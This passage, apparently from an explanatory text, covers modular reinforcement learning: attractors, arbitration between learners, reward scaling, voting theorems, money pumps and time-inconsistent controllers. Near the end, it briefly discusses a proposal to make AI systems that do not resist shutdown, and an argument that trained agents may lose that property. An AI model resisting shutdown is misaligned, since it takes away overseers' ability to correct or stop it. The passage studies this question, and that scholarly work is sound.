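The agent stays. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it stays again and never earns any reward. Learner 1 values staying at 0.9 because it calculates as if the agent will take goal 1 on the next step. Learner 2 calculates as if the agent will take goal 2. The agent can take only one of them on that step, so staying for a step is worth at most 0.9.

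Laroche and colleagues traced the error to the way each learner updates its values. In the usual method, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and "best" means best for that learner. They call this *egocentric planning*. If we add up the learners' values, the total for an action that leads to situation *x*′ is

*r* + γ [*w*₁ max *Q*₁(*x*′, ·) + … + *w*ₙ max *Q*ₙ(*x*′, ·)],

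where *r* is the total immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and each "max" picks that learner's favourite action. But the agent can take only one action in *x*′, so the calculation should have been

*r* + γ max [*w*₁*Q*₁(*x*′, ·) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*x*′, ·)],

with one action for everybody. The sum of the separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and it is larger whenever no single action suits every learner best. In the example, the sum of the maxima is 2 and the maximum of the sum of the two learners' real options is 1. The agent therefore overvalues exactly those situations in which its learners disagree.

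An *attractor* is a situation in which this error is large enough to make staying the best-looking choice. Formally, *x* is an attractor if

max [*w*₁*Q*₁(*x*, ·) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*x*, ·)] < γ [*w*₁ max *Q*₁(*x*, ·) + … + *w*ₙ max *Q*ₙ(*x*, ·)].

The values in this inequality are those of the actions already available. The left side is the highest total among them. The right side is the total for waiting one step, calculated as if each learner's preferred action would be taken next. Laroche and colleagues proved that an agent with egocentric learners prefers to stay in a situation, if it can, exactly when this inequality holds.

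In the two-goal example, the agent can stay where it is even when the rewards are unequal. It stays whenever the discounted sum of the two rewards exceeds the larger reward. With rewards of 1 and 0.8, staying scores 1.62 and going to the larger reward scores 1, so the agent stays. With rewards of 10 and 1, staying scores 9.9 and going to the larger reward scores 10, so the agent goes.

Attractors also occur in ordinary navigation. Suppose an agent in a grid has a wall directly to its south and fruits two squares away to the north, east and west. It can't move diagonally, and walking into the wall leaves it where it is. A fruit counts as 1 if the agent can collect it on its next move, and each extra move needed multiplies that value by 0.9. Stepping north brings the agent closer to one fruit and further from the other two, for a total of 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³, or about 2.36. Walking into the wall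 takes one turn and leaves all three fruits two moves away, for a total of 3 × 0.9², or 2.43. Because the second total is higher and the agent's position hasn't changed, it walks into the wall forever.

This resembles Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. The donkey could break its tie by tossing a coin. Laroche and colleagues point out that randomness doesn't solve the agent's problem, because its scores of 2.43 and 2.36 aren't tied. Suppose a random move carries the agent one square north, right next to a fruit. Eating the fruit now scores 1 + 2 × 0.9⁴, or 2.31, while going back south scores 2.43 again, so the agent turns back. With a run of random moves, the agent might occasionally reach a fruit, but only by chance.

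An agent in an attractor can keep moving. If we replace the wall in the example with a fourth fruit two squares to the south, every available action moves the agent. Once it steps out in some direction, returning scores 3.24 and eating the fruit scores 2.97, so it goes back. It would pace around the middle of the four fruits without ever eating one.

### Where attractors cannot arise

Laroche and colleagues proved that two conditions rule out attractors. The first is that every learner is *progressive*, meaning no action is worse for it than losing one turn. This can be true in scheduling, where each learner handles one job and working on another only delays its own. It is false in most navigation, because a step away from a goal loses two turns, one to go and one to come back. For example, on square 10 of the corridor, the food learner values a step right at 0.28 but would value waiting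 at 0.31.

The second condition covers navigation in which moves have predictable results, every move can be undone and no reward is negative. Attractors can't arise there if the discount factor is at most 1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of actions. With two actions the limit is 1, so the corridor agent, which can only step left or right, has no attractors at any discount factor. With four directions the limit is 1/3. To get stuck, though, an agent needs an action that keeps it in place, such as walking into a wall, and this leaves fewer directions that lead to different goals. The practical limit for Pac-Boy is therefore 1/2, the same discount factor at which the three-fruit problem starts.

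A low discount factor avoids the problem by making the agent short-sighted. At 0.4, a step towards one of the three fruits scores 0.53 and walking into the wall scores 0.48, so the agent moves. But a fruit six moves away is worth only 0.01. Even without attractors, an agent with egocentric learners may not find the best plan, though it will keep making progress on something.

### Learners that predict the arbitrator's choices

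Alternatively, each learner can value an action as if the agent will act at random afterwards, which is called *agnostic planning*. Since every learner then averages over the same random actions, the values add up correctly and no attractors arise. In the two-goal example, each learner values staying at about 0.43, the total is 0.86, and the agent takes a goal. The drawback is that the agent becomes too cautious. It will avoid a bridge, for example, because an agent moving at random would probably fall off. Agnostic planning only guarantees better results than acting at random, although an earlier program used it successfully in the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*.

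Laroche and colleagues proposed *empathic planning*, in which each learner predicts what the arbitrator will choose and values actions accordingly. If the arbitrator would take goal 1 on the next step, learner 1 values staying at 0.9 and learner 2 values it at 0. The total of 0.9 is less than 1, so the agent takes a goal immediately. More generally, when all learners evaluate the same next action, the sum of their values follows the same equation as the values of a single learner with the combined reward, so if every learner can see the full situation, the modular agent ends up with the best policy for that reward.

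Russell and Zimdars had earlier shown that summing the learners' values leads to the best overall policy if each learner uses Sarsa, a method that updates values from the action the agent actually takes next. The result is generally worse if each learner uses Q-learning, which updates from the action with the highest estimated value for that learner.

One drawback of empathic planning is that a learner with a partial view can't predict the arbitrator's choices accurately. The learner for one fruit doesn't receive the positions of the other fruits and the ghosts, so it can only estimate what the agent will do. Giving it the full state would leave it with the same 10²⁸ situations as a single learner. With a partial view, learning is no longer guaranteed to settle, although Laroche and colleagues never saw it fail to do so in their experiments. Another drawback is that the learners become less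 independent. An empathic food learner's values describe how much food this particular agent will find, so adding a water learner changes them.

The Pac-Boy experiments mostly fit the theory. Pac-Boy gained 1 point for each fruit and lost 10 for touching a ghost, and the game ended after 300 steps or when no fruit was left. With egocentric learners and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stopped, moving only when a ghost came close. It avoided the ghosts perfectly but scored barely better than a simple single learner. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same design played almost perfectly. The agnostic agent did fairly well but rarely ate every fruit, because it kept too far from the ghosts. The empathic agent was close to perfect with a discount factor of 0.9, although it too had trouble with the last few fruits.

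The short-sighted egocentric agent, which had a discount factor of 0.4, did as well as the empathic agent only when its rewards were exact. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric learners could no longer detect distant fruits. The empathic agent outperformed them even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance.

### Agents with several bodily needs

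Better coordination is one reason to be interested in modular agents, and Dulberg and colleagues asked whether disagreement between learners could also be useful. Their agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had four internal variables, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, which all started at 0.5. Each variable fell slightly on every step and rose when the agent stood where the matching resource was plentiful. The agent had to bring all four to 5 and keep them there. It had one life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while these levels were falling.

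The modular agent added up its four networks' values with equal weights. Each network was rewarded for reducing the squared distance between its own variable and the target. With a target of 5, raising a variable from 3 to 3.5 reduced the squared distance from 4 to 2.25 and earned a reward of 1.75, while raising it from 4.5 to 5 earned only 0.25. A variable far below its target could therefore influence the total more than one close to it, without any separate mechanism for urgency.

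Dulberg and colleagues compared this agent with a single network that had one reward for all four variables. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received the four internal levels and the resources on the nine nearest squares as input.

The clearest difference was in exploration. Agents like these usually begin by acting at random and gradually rely more on what they have learned. The single learner did better with a longer period of random action. The modular agent did equally well with any period, and even with almost none it matched or beat the best single learners. The researchers suggest that an action that exploits one learner's knowledge is exploration for the others. When the food learner takes the corridor agent to the left end, the water learner finds out what is there without any random steps.

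The modular agent also coped better with a sudden change. Halfway through the agent's life, the researchers held one variable at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced, whatever the agent did. The modular agent kept the other three variables near their targets. In the single learner, those three drifted away and showed no clear recovery. Every network in the modular agent received the value of 20 as an input, but presumably three of them had learned to give that variable little weight because it had never affected their rewards.

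A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages across a wider range of simulated environments. It also finds that modular agents still performed well as the number of needs grew, and attributes this to their built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations.

These are good reasons to expect modularity to help when an agent has to learn quickly in a changing world, but weaker reasons to expect that adding up values is safe. In the 2022 experiments, both agents used a discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers chose because it suited the single learner. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of its full amount, so the modular agent probably discounted later rewards too heavily to get stuck in the attractors that stopped Pac-Boy at a discount factor of 0.9. The two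 agents' rewards also differed slightly, because the single learner's reward came from the square root of the summed fourth powers of the distances rather than from the sum of the four separate rewards. A single learner trained on exactly that sum would have been a cleaner comparison.

The four variables also had the same target, starting level and rate of decline, so their values were easy to compare. This is often not the case when different people design learners for different purposes.

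### Rewards on different scales

The size of a reward is partly arbitrary. If someone multiplies all of the water learner's rewards by ten, its values become ten times larger but its ranking of actions stays the same. By itself, it would behave exactly as before. But in a sum, the change can reverse the agent's choices. On square 1 of the corridor, next to the food, the values are as follows:

| | Step left, to the food | Step right |
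| --- | --- | --- |
| Food learner | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Water learner | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Total with the water reward multiplied by ten | 1.99 | 2.08 |

With the larger reward, the agent turns from food one step away and heads for water at the far end. This is sensible if water is really ten times as important, but a mistake if the water learner's programmer chose the larger numbers arbitrarily.

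One remedy is to put all values on the same scale before adding them. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, rescaled each learner's values so that its worst action scored 0 and its best scored 1. He showed how this can go wrong with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall. One learner scores turning left, going straight and turning right at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the other scores them at 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot drives into the wall, although each learner alone would have turned.

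Rescaling also removes information about how much is at stake. A learner that values all actions nearly equally gets the same range, from 0 to 1, as a learner facing a disaster. To address this, Tajmajer gave each learner a second output, which he called a decision value, that predicts how much reward or punishment is near. The arbitrator uses this value as the learner's weight, so the weights change with the situation. Suppose the first learner handles collisions and has a weight of 0.9 near the wall, while the cleaning learner has a weight of 0.2. The totals become 0.2 for left, 0.64 for straight and 0.9 for right, so the robot turns right.

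Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, stopped adding the learners' values together. They wanted programmers to be able to combine learners written by other people without first adjusting the rewards. Because a result related to Arrow's theorem about voting rules out a perfect method of combining the learners' preferences, they made the arbitrator a learner with its own reward. Its only actions are choosing which of the other learners controls the agent. It learns from how well the agent does after each choice and doesn't use the other learners' values, so the scales of those values don't matter.

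Simpkins and Isbell tested a learning arbitrator on a simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf. Each task had its own learner, and the arbitrator's reward was 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, an agent that added up the learners' values settled at a lower score than before. The agent with the learning arbitrator scored about as well as the adding agent had originally, and the rescaling did not affect it. It learned to put the wolf learner in charge when the wolf was close and the food learner otherwise. It worked equally well with Sarsa and Q-learning, because egocentric values do no harm when they aren't added together.

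Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge two weaknesses in this design. The agent can only do what one of its learners ranks first, so it can't take an action that is second best for both but best overall. Someone also has to decide how much food is worth compared with safety when writing the arbitrator's reward, a question the engineer had avoided by giving each learner its own reward. If the rabbit behaves as if it had one goal, that goal comes mainly from the arbitrator's reward.

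### Recent agents with learned arbitration

Newer designs also try to give control to the right learner at the right time. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), each objective has its own policy, and the policies bid for control at regular intervals. Each policy learns how to act and also learns to bid according to how urgent its objective is. The highest bidder controls the agent until the next auction. Engineers can add or remove objectives while the agent is in use, which is difficult with a single learner. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) first measures how strongly the objectives conflict and routes control among several policies. It reports more efficient learning and greater robustness in robot control and in language models, including models trained on human feedback.

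It is harder to tell whether the arbitrator itself causes such gains. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, took the reliability idea from brain research by Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty. Their agent combined five versions of DQN, the Atari-playing program, and gave more weight to versions with smaller recent prediction errors. They tested it on 26 Atari games in which the objective and the amount of randomness in the controls changed every 200,000 steps. The agent had the best results in 15 of them. Averaged over comparisons, it won 50.5% of the time, and the closest of three rivals won 22.6%.

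Jang and Kim then replaced the arbitration with a random choice among the five versions, and performance was similar. They concluded that much of the gain came from having varied learners, probably because each one trained mostly on experience that suited it. The result is also weak evidence about conflict between goals, since all five versions were estimating the same reward.

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) tested an agent that had to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Four controllers, "stabilize", "avoid", "approach" and "explore", each produced a movement and a priority. A learned arbitrator turned the priorities into weights and used them to blend the movements. The controllers had different jobs, but a single reward trained the whole system. Over six training runs, the agent's average score was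 −2,799, compared with −3,778 for a standard network with memory and −4,728 for one without. All three had similar numbers of parameters.

The results suggest, but don't establish, that the modular agent does better than the network with memory. The gap was 979 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 964 for the modular agent and 628 for the network. The agents ranked in the same order in another experiment with three runs, although all the scores were much higher.

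By the end of training, the arbitrator was giving almost all the weight to one controller at a time. Staples measured how evenly it spread control, on a scale where equal shares for all four controllers would score 1.39. The result was 0.046, which corresponds to roughly 99% of the weight on a single controller. This was partly because the training penalised the arbitrator for sharing control. The measure doesn't show whether control passed from "approach" to "avoid" when the predator came near, or whether the same controller was in charge throughout. Staples notes that decisive arbitration doesn't guarantee good switching, and proposes rewarding different controllers for taking charge in different circumstances.

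## When do several controllers act as if they had one goal?

An arbitrator can be as decisive as the one Staples trained and still leave an agent with inconsistent choices. Much depends on the rule it uses to combine the controllers' scores. Suppose an agent has three controllers and can end up with one of three items, A, B or C, which the controllers score like this:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
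| Controller 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Controller 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Controller 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each controller has a stable ranking, and if one of them always had control, the agent would adopt that controller's ranking. Under other rules, with the same nine numbers, the agent can cycle endlessly through the options, have a stable ranking of its own, or never change what it has.

### Majority voting and money pumps

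If the controllers vote on each pair of items, the agent prefers A to B with the votes of controllers 1 and 3, B to C with the votes of 1 and 2, and C to A with the votes of 2 and 3.

A trader can make money from this cycle. Suppose the agent holds C, and every controller counts a one-cent fee as a loss of 0.01 points. The trader offers B in exchange for C and a cent. Two controllers gain a full point each from the swap, so the agent accepts. It then pays a cent to swap B for A and another to swap A for C. It now holds C again but has three cents less. All three controllers rank this below the starting point, although a majority approved every trade. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*.

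An agent that knows all three offers in advance can escape this pump. It can work out that taking A means ending up with C, because a majority will then swap A for C. Since a majority ranks B above C, the agent pays one cent for B and stops there. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore constructs trickier sequences, which cost an inconsistent agent money even if it knows every offer in advance.

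Majority voting doesn't always produce a cycle. If controller 3 scored A, B and C at 1, 2 and 3, B would beat both A and C, and C would beat A, which gives a consistent ranking of B, C, A.

### Arrow's theorem and the ideal arbitrator

No better voting rule removes the problem for every possible set of controllers. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for groups of people in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives four conditions that a good rule should meet. It should handle any coherent individual rankings, follow unanimous preferences, avoid making one individual a dictator, and compare two options using only the individuals' rankings of those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*). With three or more options, no rule that always produces a consistent ranking meets all four.

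In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) applied this kind of result to modular agents whose learners may have conflicting goals. As Simpkins and Isbell restate it, an ideal arbitrator would handle any set of learners, choose an action whenever every learner prefers it, ignore irrelevant alternatives and never let one learner win every time. Its choice would also stay the same if one learner's values were rescaled. No arbitrator can meet all of these conditions when there are three or more actions.

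The result depends on the requirement about rescaling. Arrow's voters submit only rankings, but learners submit values, which also show how strongly they favour an action. A weighted sum of these values meets the other four requirements and fails only when a learner's values are rescaled. The result also depends on allowing negative values, like those of a learner punished for meeting a wolf. If all values were positive, the arbitrator could multiply them instead of adding them. Doubling one learner's values would then double every action's product and leave the order of the actions unchanged.

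An engineer therefore has to give something up, but can choose what. Bhat and colleagues favoured a "benevolent dictator", a module that decides which learner acts, and Simpkins and Isbell's learning arbitrator follows that suggestion. An engineer with three known learners only needs a rule that works for those three, so the theorem is also less restrictive than it may seem.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a similar point about training on human ratings. The standard method fits a score to each response, assuming that the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. This gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the fitted order of two responses depends on the other comparisons in the data. Designers usually make this choice without stating it.

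A good rule for combining preferences may need to consider options other than the two being compared. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) borrows an example from Pearce about five children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under another, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The first plan wins by four votes to one. To see why it is the wrong choice, we need to know how the four compare losing a toy with outcomes that neither plan would bring them, such as their own death.

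### Fixed weights

Suppose the agent gives its controllers fixed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then adds up the weighted scores. Item A gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2, B gets 2.1 and C gets 1.7. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, whichever items are on offer. The trader can't lead it around a cycle of paid swaps, because it pays a fee only when a swap raises its total by more than the fee, and a total that keeps rising never returns to where it started. An observer couldn't tell this agent from one with a single controller that scores the items at 2.2, 2.1 and 1.7.

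In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum is the only possibility. The conditions cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. Each controller's preferences, and those of the agent as a whole, must satisfy four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems*:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, one is better than the other or they are equally good.
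- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its *utility*, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility. Harsanyi's other condition is that the agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever every controller is.

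The proof starts from the condition about indifference, which implies that the agent's value for a gamble can depend only on the controllers' average scores for it. For each controller and for the agent, a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes has a value halfway between theirs. The formula that turns the controllers' scores into the agent's value must therefore preserve these averages, so it has to be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant.

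A rule that breaks these conditions may look fairer, but it can lead the agent to give things up repeatedly for no gain. Suppose the agent maximizes the average score of its least satisfied controller. A, B and C each have a lowest score of 1, so the agent is indifferent among them. A random draw that gives each item a one-third chance has an average score of 2 for every controller, so the agent would give something up for the draw. But once the draw has produced, say, B, the lowest score is 1 again, and the agent would give something up for another draw.

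Peitler and Schlag point out that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and they derive two ways to choose them from slightly weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Both rescale each individual's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add the scores with equal weights. One takes the worst and best from all possible options, and the other takes them from only the options currently available.

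If each controller's scores are rescaled over only the available items, then when there are two items, each controller gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other, and adding the scores is the same as counting votes. The majority cycle and the money pump then return. Tajmajer's modular agent also rescaled each learner's values over the available actions, though it gave the learners different weights. Rescaling over all possible items avoids the cycle, but someone has to decide which items count as possible.

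Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the controllers agree about probabilities. Suppose a lever delivers food if a hidden light is red and water if it is green. The food learner puts the chance of red at 90%, and the water learner puts the chance of green at 90%. Each values its own reward at 1 and the other's at 0, so both value pulling the lever at 0.9 and prefer it to a snack they value at 0.7. But they couldn't both prefer the lever if they shared one estimate of the light's colour. If they agreed that the chance of red was *p*, the lever would be worth *p* to the food learner and 1 − *p* to the water learner, an average of 0.5, which is less than the snack is worth. Peitler and Schlag cite results by Mongin showing that, when beliefs differ, a group can't in general both follow unanimous preferences and act on one consistent set of probabilities.

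Fixed weights can't correct wrong scores either. The agents stuck in attractors had fixed weights, but each learner calculated its values as if its own preferred action would be taken at the next step.

### Taking turns at random

The agent can also use the weights as probabilities, drawing one controller at random and taking the action that controller ranks first. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

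Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this sort of averaging with multiplication. They represent each subagent as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. A subagent does well if it gave high probability to the outcomes that occur, which they measure by the average logarithm of that probability.

Suppose two subagents both give an outcome X a probability of 80%. The first gives Y 19% and Z 1%, and the second gives Y 1% and Z 19%. Acting alone, each scores −0.54 by its own standard. If the combined agent averages their probabilities, it gets 80%, 10% and 10%, and both scores fall to −0.81. If it instead multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%, it gets about 90%, 5% and 5%. Both scores are then −0.51, higher than when each acts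 alone, because the combined agent concentrates on the outcome that both favour.

Lee and colleagues proved that averaging subagents' probabilities can never benefit one subagent without harming another. Multiplying the probabilities can benefit all of them if there are at least three outcomes, but not if there are only two. For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights benefits everyone. Multiplying probabilities amounts to taking a weighted sum of their logarithms. Many neural networks, including language models, add up scores and turn the totals into probabilities, so the mathematics applies to any division of those scores into parts.

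Lee and colleagues proved that any agent of this type can be split into any number of distinct subagents, which makes hidden controllers hard to identify. Our weighted totals of 2.2, 2.1 and 1.7 could come from the original three controllers or just as well from two controllers with equal weights, one scoring the items at 4, 1 and 2 and the other at 0.4, 3.2 and 1.4. A combination of subagents that fits a network's behaviour is therefore not evidence that the network contains those subagents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the parts in their theory need not match any circuit inside a real model.

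### Vetoes and missing preferences

If any controller can block a swap that lowers its score, the agent keeps whichever item it holds, because every alternative is worse for at least one controller. The trader therefore can't get any money from it.

This agent violates completeness because it neither prefers one of A and B to the other nor treats them as equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the *small improvement test*, which distinguishes these two cases. If two options are equally good, a slight improvement to one should make the agent prefer it. With equal weights of one third, our items all total 2, so adding 0.1 to every controller's score for B makes the agent prefer B. Under vetoes, an agent that holds A still refuses the improved B, because controller 1 scores the improved B at 2.1 and A at 3. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential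 gap*.

Wang argues that an agent built to maximise a weighted sum can't represent such a gap, because the sum always ranks one option higher or declares a tie. A self-driving car, for example, may choose its path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims the weights express a considered view of how to share out risk. An agent could instead list every option that can't be improved on one objective without loss on another. But that list could include both preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, so it doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones.

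John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, once took preferential gaps as a reason to model agents as committees. He and David Lorell recount the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, a reply to his earlier post *Why Subagents?* His main example was a financial market. Traders refuse deals that make them worse off, so nobody can pump the market for money. But the market needn't have a utility function, because its preferences can depend on how it reached its current state. Wentworth concluded that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences could be viewed as a committee whose members each have a veto.

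He later changed his mind, because a committee with vetoes can miss gains for every member. Suppose every controller scores a fourth item, D, 0.5 below A. Half the time the agent holds D and someone offers it B. The rest of the time it holds B and someone offers it A. Controllers 1 and 3 veto the swap from D to B, and controller 2 vetoes the swap from B to A, so the agent ends up with D half the time and B half the time.

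If the controllers agreed beforehand to allow both swaps, the agent would end up with A and B half the time each. In effect, A would replace D, and every controller's average score would rise by 0.25. If one offer were more common than the other, the controllers could allow the more common swap only some of the time, so that B turned up as often as before. An agent that allows both swaps ranks A above B and B above D, like an agent with one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have an incentive to make such contracts until they act as a single utility maximiser.

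With only A, B and C, the controllers have nothing to gain from a contract of this kind, because there is no pair in which every controller prefers the same item. The argument needs such a pair, like A and D, and a third item that the agent can't rank against either of them.

The contract must also be binding, because controller 2 loses two points by honoring it when the agent has B and someone offers A. Wentworth and Lorell add that the controllers must agree about which offers are likely, and that bargaining between them must not break down. The controllers must also plan ahead when they make the contract, although in the basic example they consider only the present swap when they trade. Controllers in a neural network don't sign a contract, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training could have the same effect by adjusting the agent's preferences before it acts.

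Thornley objects to the broader claim that any sufficiently advanced agent will act like a utility maximiser because it would otherwise lose things it values. He examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which preferences a utility function can represent, but losses play no part in it. The complete class theorem does concern losing strategies, but it assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson offers a money pump argument for completeness, but Thornley replies that it depends on a doubtful assumption about how agents choose.

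The pump works on an agent that doesn't automatically keep what it has. If the agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and D, it might swap A for B and then B for D. It now has D, although it could have kept A, which every controller scores higher. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it may keep B but must refuse D. Refusing D doesn't go against its preferences, because it didn't prefer D to B. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

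An agent that always refuses D after giving up A could still swap B for D if it had never been able to have A. Its choices depend on its history, so no fixed ranking of the items describes them, not even one that puts B above D.

Thornley's policy stops an agent from ending up with something worse than it has turned down. The agent with vetoes is already safe from that, but half the time it still has D when it could have had A, and this is the loss that Wentworth and Lorell's contract addresses. So incomplete preferences don't necessarily make an agent exploitable, but they can make it less successful than its controllers would like.

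The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, that safeguard could disappear. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the proposal fails unless someone finds a way around their argument.

### Weights that change with context

Many arbitrators change their weights over time. In reliability-based arbitration, for example, a controller's weight rises and falls with its recent prediction accuracy. Suppose our agent uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the morning and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the evening. In the morning it ranks A first, then B, then C. In the evening A totals 1.7, B 2.2 and C 2.1, so it ranks B first, then C, then A.

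The agent's preferences contain no cycle in the morning or in the evening, but they reverse between the two. Every morning it will trade B and a cent for A, and every evening it will trade A and a cent for B, so a trader can take two cents from it each day. An experimenter who tested the agent only in the mornings would find nothing wrong.

Whether the trader is exploiting the agent depends on what the agent gets from the items between trades. People who pay to store their coats in spring and get them back in autumn are not being money-pumped, because they need coats only in winter. Similarly, if A is useful in the morning and B in the evening, an agent that pays to swap them each day has one stable ranking of items at different times of day. But if the agent uses only the item it holds at the end of the week, it gets nothing for the daily fees.

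The same distinction applies to reliability. When the weights of a habit and a planner change, the change reflects new evidence about how to get the same reward, and reversing an earlier choice may correct a mistake. But if someone rearranged the corridor so that the food learner predicted poorly, an arbitrator that weighted the food and water learners by accuracy would shift towards water, even if the agent needed food as much as before.

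An arbitrator with its own reward can switch control between learners without this problem. The arbitrator in Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit did this, using its single reward to compare a meal in one context with safety in another.

### Controllers with different time horizons

Even with fixed weights, an agent can make inconsistent choices if its controllers discount the future at different rates. Suppose two controllers have the same reward function but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The agent weights them equally and can have either 1 unit of reward now or 1.4 units one step later. The first controller assigns the later reward a value of 1.26, which favors waiting, while the second assigns it 0.70, which favors taking the 1 unit now. The average is 0.98, which is less than 1, so the agent doesn't wait.

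If both rewards are five steps further away, the values are different:

| | 1 unit in five steps | 1.4 units in six steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient controller (0.9) | 0.590 | 0.744 |
| Impatient controller (0.5) | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.383 |

Now the agent prefers to wait for the larger reward. Neither controller has changed its ranking. The impatient controller's values shrink so quickly with distance that it has little influence on choices about the distant future. Its influence returns as the rewards approach, and the agent abandons its plan to wait.

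A trader can exploit this too. Suppose the agent is due to receive the early reward. Five steps ahead, the agent pays 0.01 to exchange that reward for the later one. When the early reward becomes available, it pays another 0.01 to change back. It ends up with the early reward, which it would have received without trading, and has lost 0.02.

The agent can also harm itself without a trader. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort and brings 1.6 units of benefit one step later, and the agent may do it once, at any time. By the averaged values, doing it now is worth 0.12, doing it on the next step is worth 0.15 and never doing it is worth 0, so the agent plans to wait. On the next step it faces the same values and puts the job off again. It therefore never does the job, which is the worst of the three options by its own averaged values.

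No single discount factor describes this agent. Under its averaged values, a reward of 1 is worth 0.70 when delayed by one step and 0.53 when delayed by two. The first step of delay multiplies the value by 0.70 and the second by 0.76, whereas a single discount factor would multiply it by the same amount at each step.

The agent can become consistent by using the weights implied by its original plan. Over five steps, the patient controller's weight in that plan is multiplied by 0.9⁵ and the impatient controller's by 0.5⁵, leaving them with 95% and 5% of the total weight. An agent that uses these shares when the early reward becomes available values the later reward at about 1.23 and waits, as planned.

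To stay consistent, the agent has to remember when it made the plan or treat the changing weights as part of its situation. Two agents in the same place with the same options may then choose differently because they started planning at different times. A reward that depends only on the present situation and action, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, can't produce such behaviour unless the situation includes this memory. Consistency also removes nearly all of the impatient controller's influence. After ten steps its share is 0.3%, so the agent acts almost exactly as if the patient controller were alone.

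### From ideal agents to trained ones

These results show which combinations of controllers can act as if they had one goal, but not that training will produce such a combination. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the usual argument that it will. An agent with cyclic preferences pays for a series of trades that takes it back to where it started, but poorer, so competition may favour agents that appear to maximise some objective, even if nobody designed them that way. But the same work points out that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power. A real agent can't perfectly update its beliefs and compare every possible course of events, so its choices may not fit a single ranking even if it has only one goal.

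The argument from competition also applies only to inconsistencies that competition penalizes. In reinforcement learning, an inconsistency changes the agent's training only if it affects the agent's rewards. Most training environments contain no trader who offers a swap in one context and its reverse in another. An agent whose controllers have different weights in the morning and the evening may therefore earn as much reward as one with fixed weights, in which case training would not select against the difference. Researchers therefore need to measure how coherent trained models are.

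Even if training produced an agent that met all of Harsanyi's conditions, so that its controllers together acted to maximize a weighted sum of their goals, his theorem would not determine the weights. An agent with a weight of 0.99 on food and 0.01 on water might go thirsty, yet its choices would be as consistent as those of an agent that weighted the two equally.

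## Why expect a trained agent to learn several goals?

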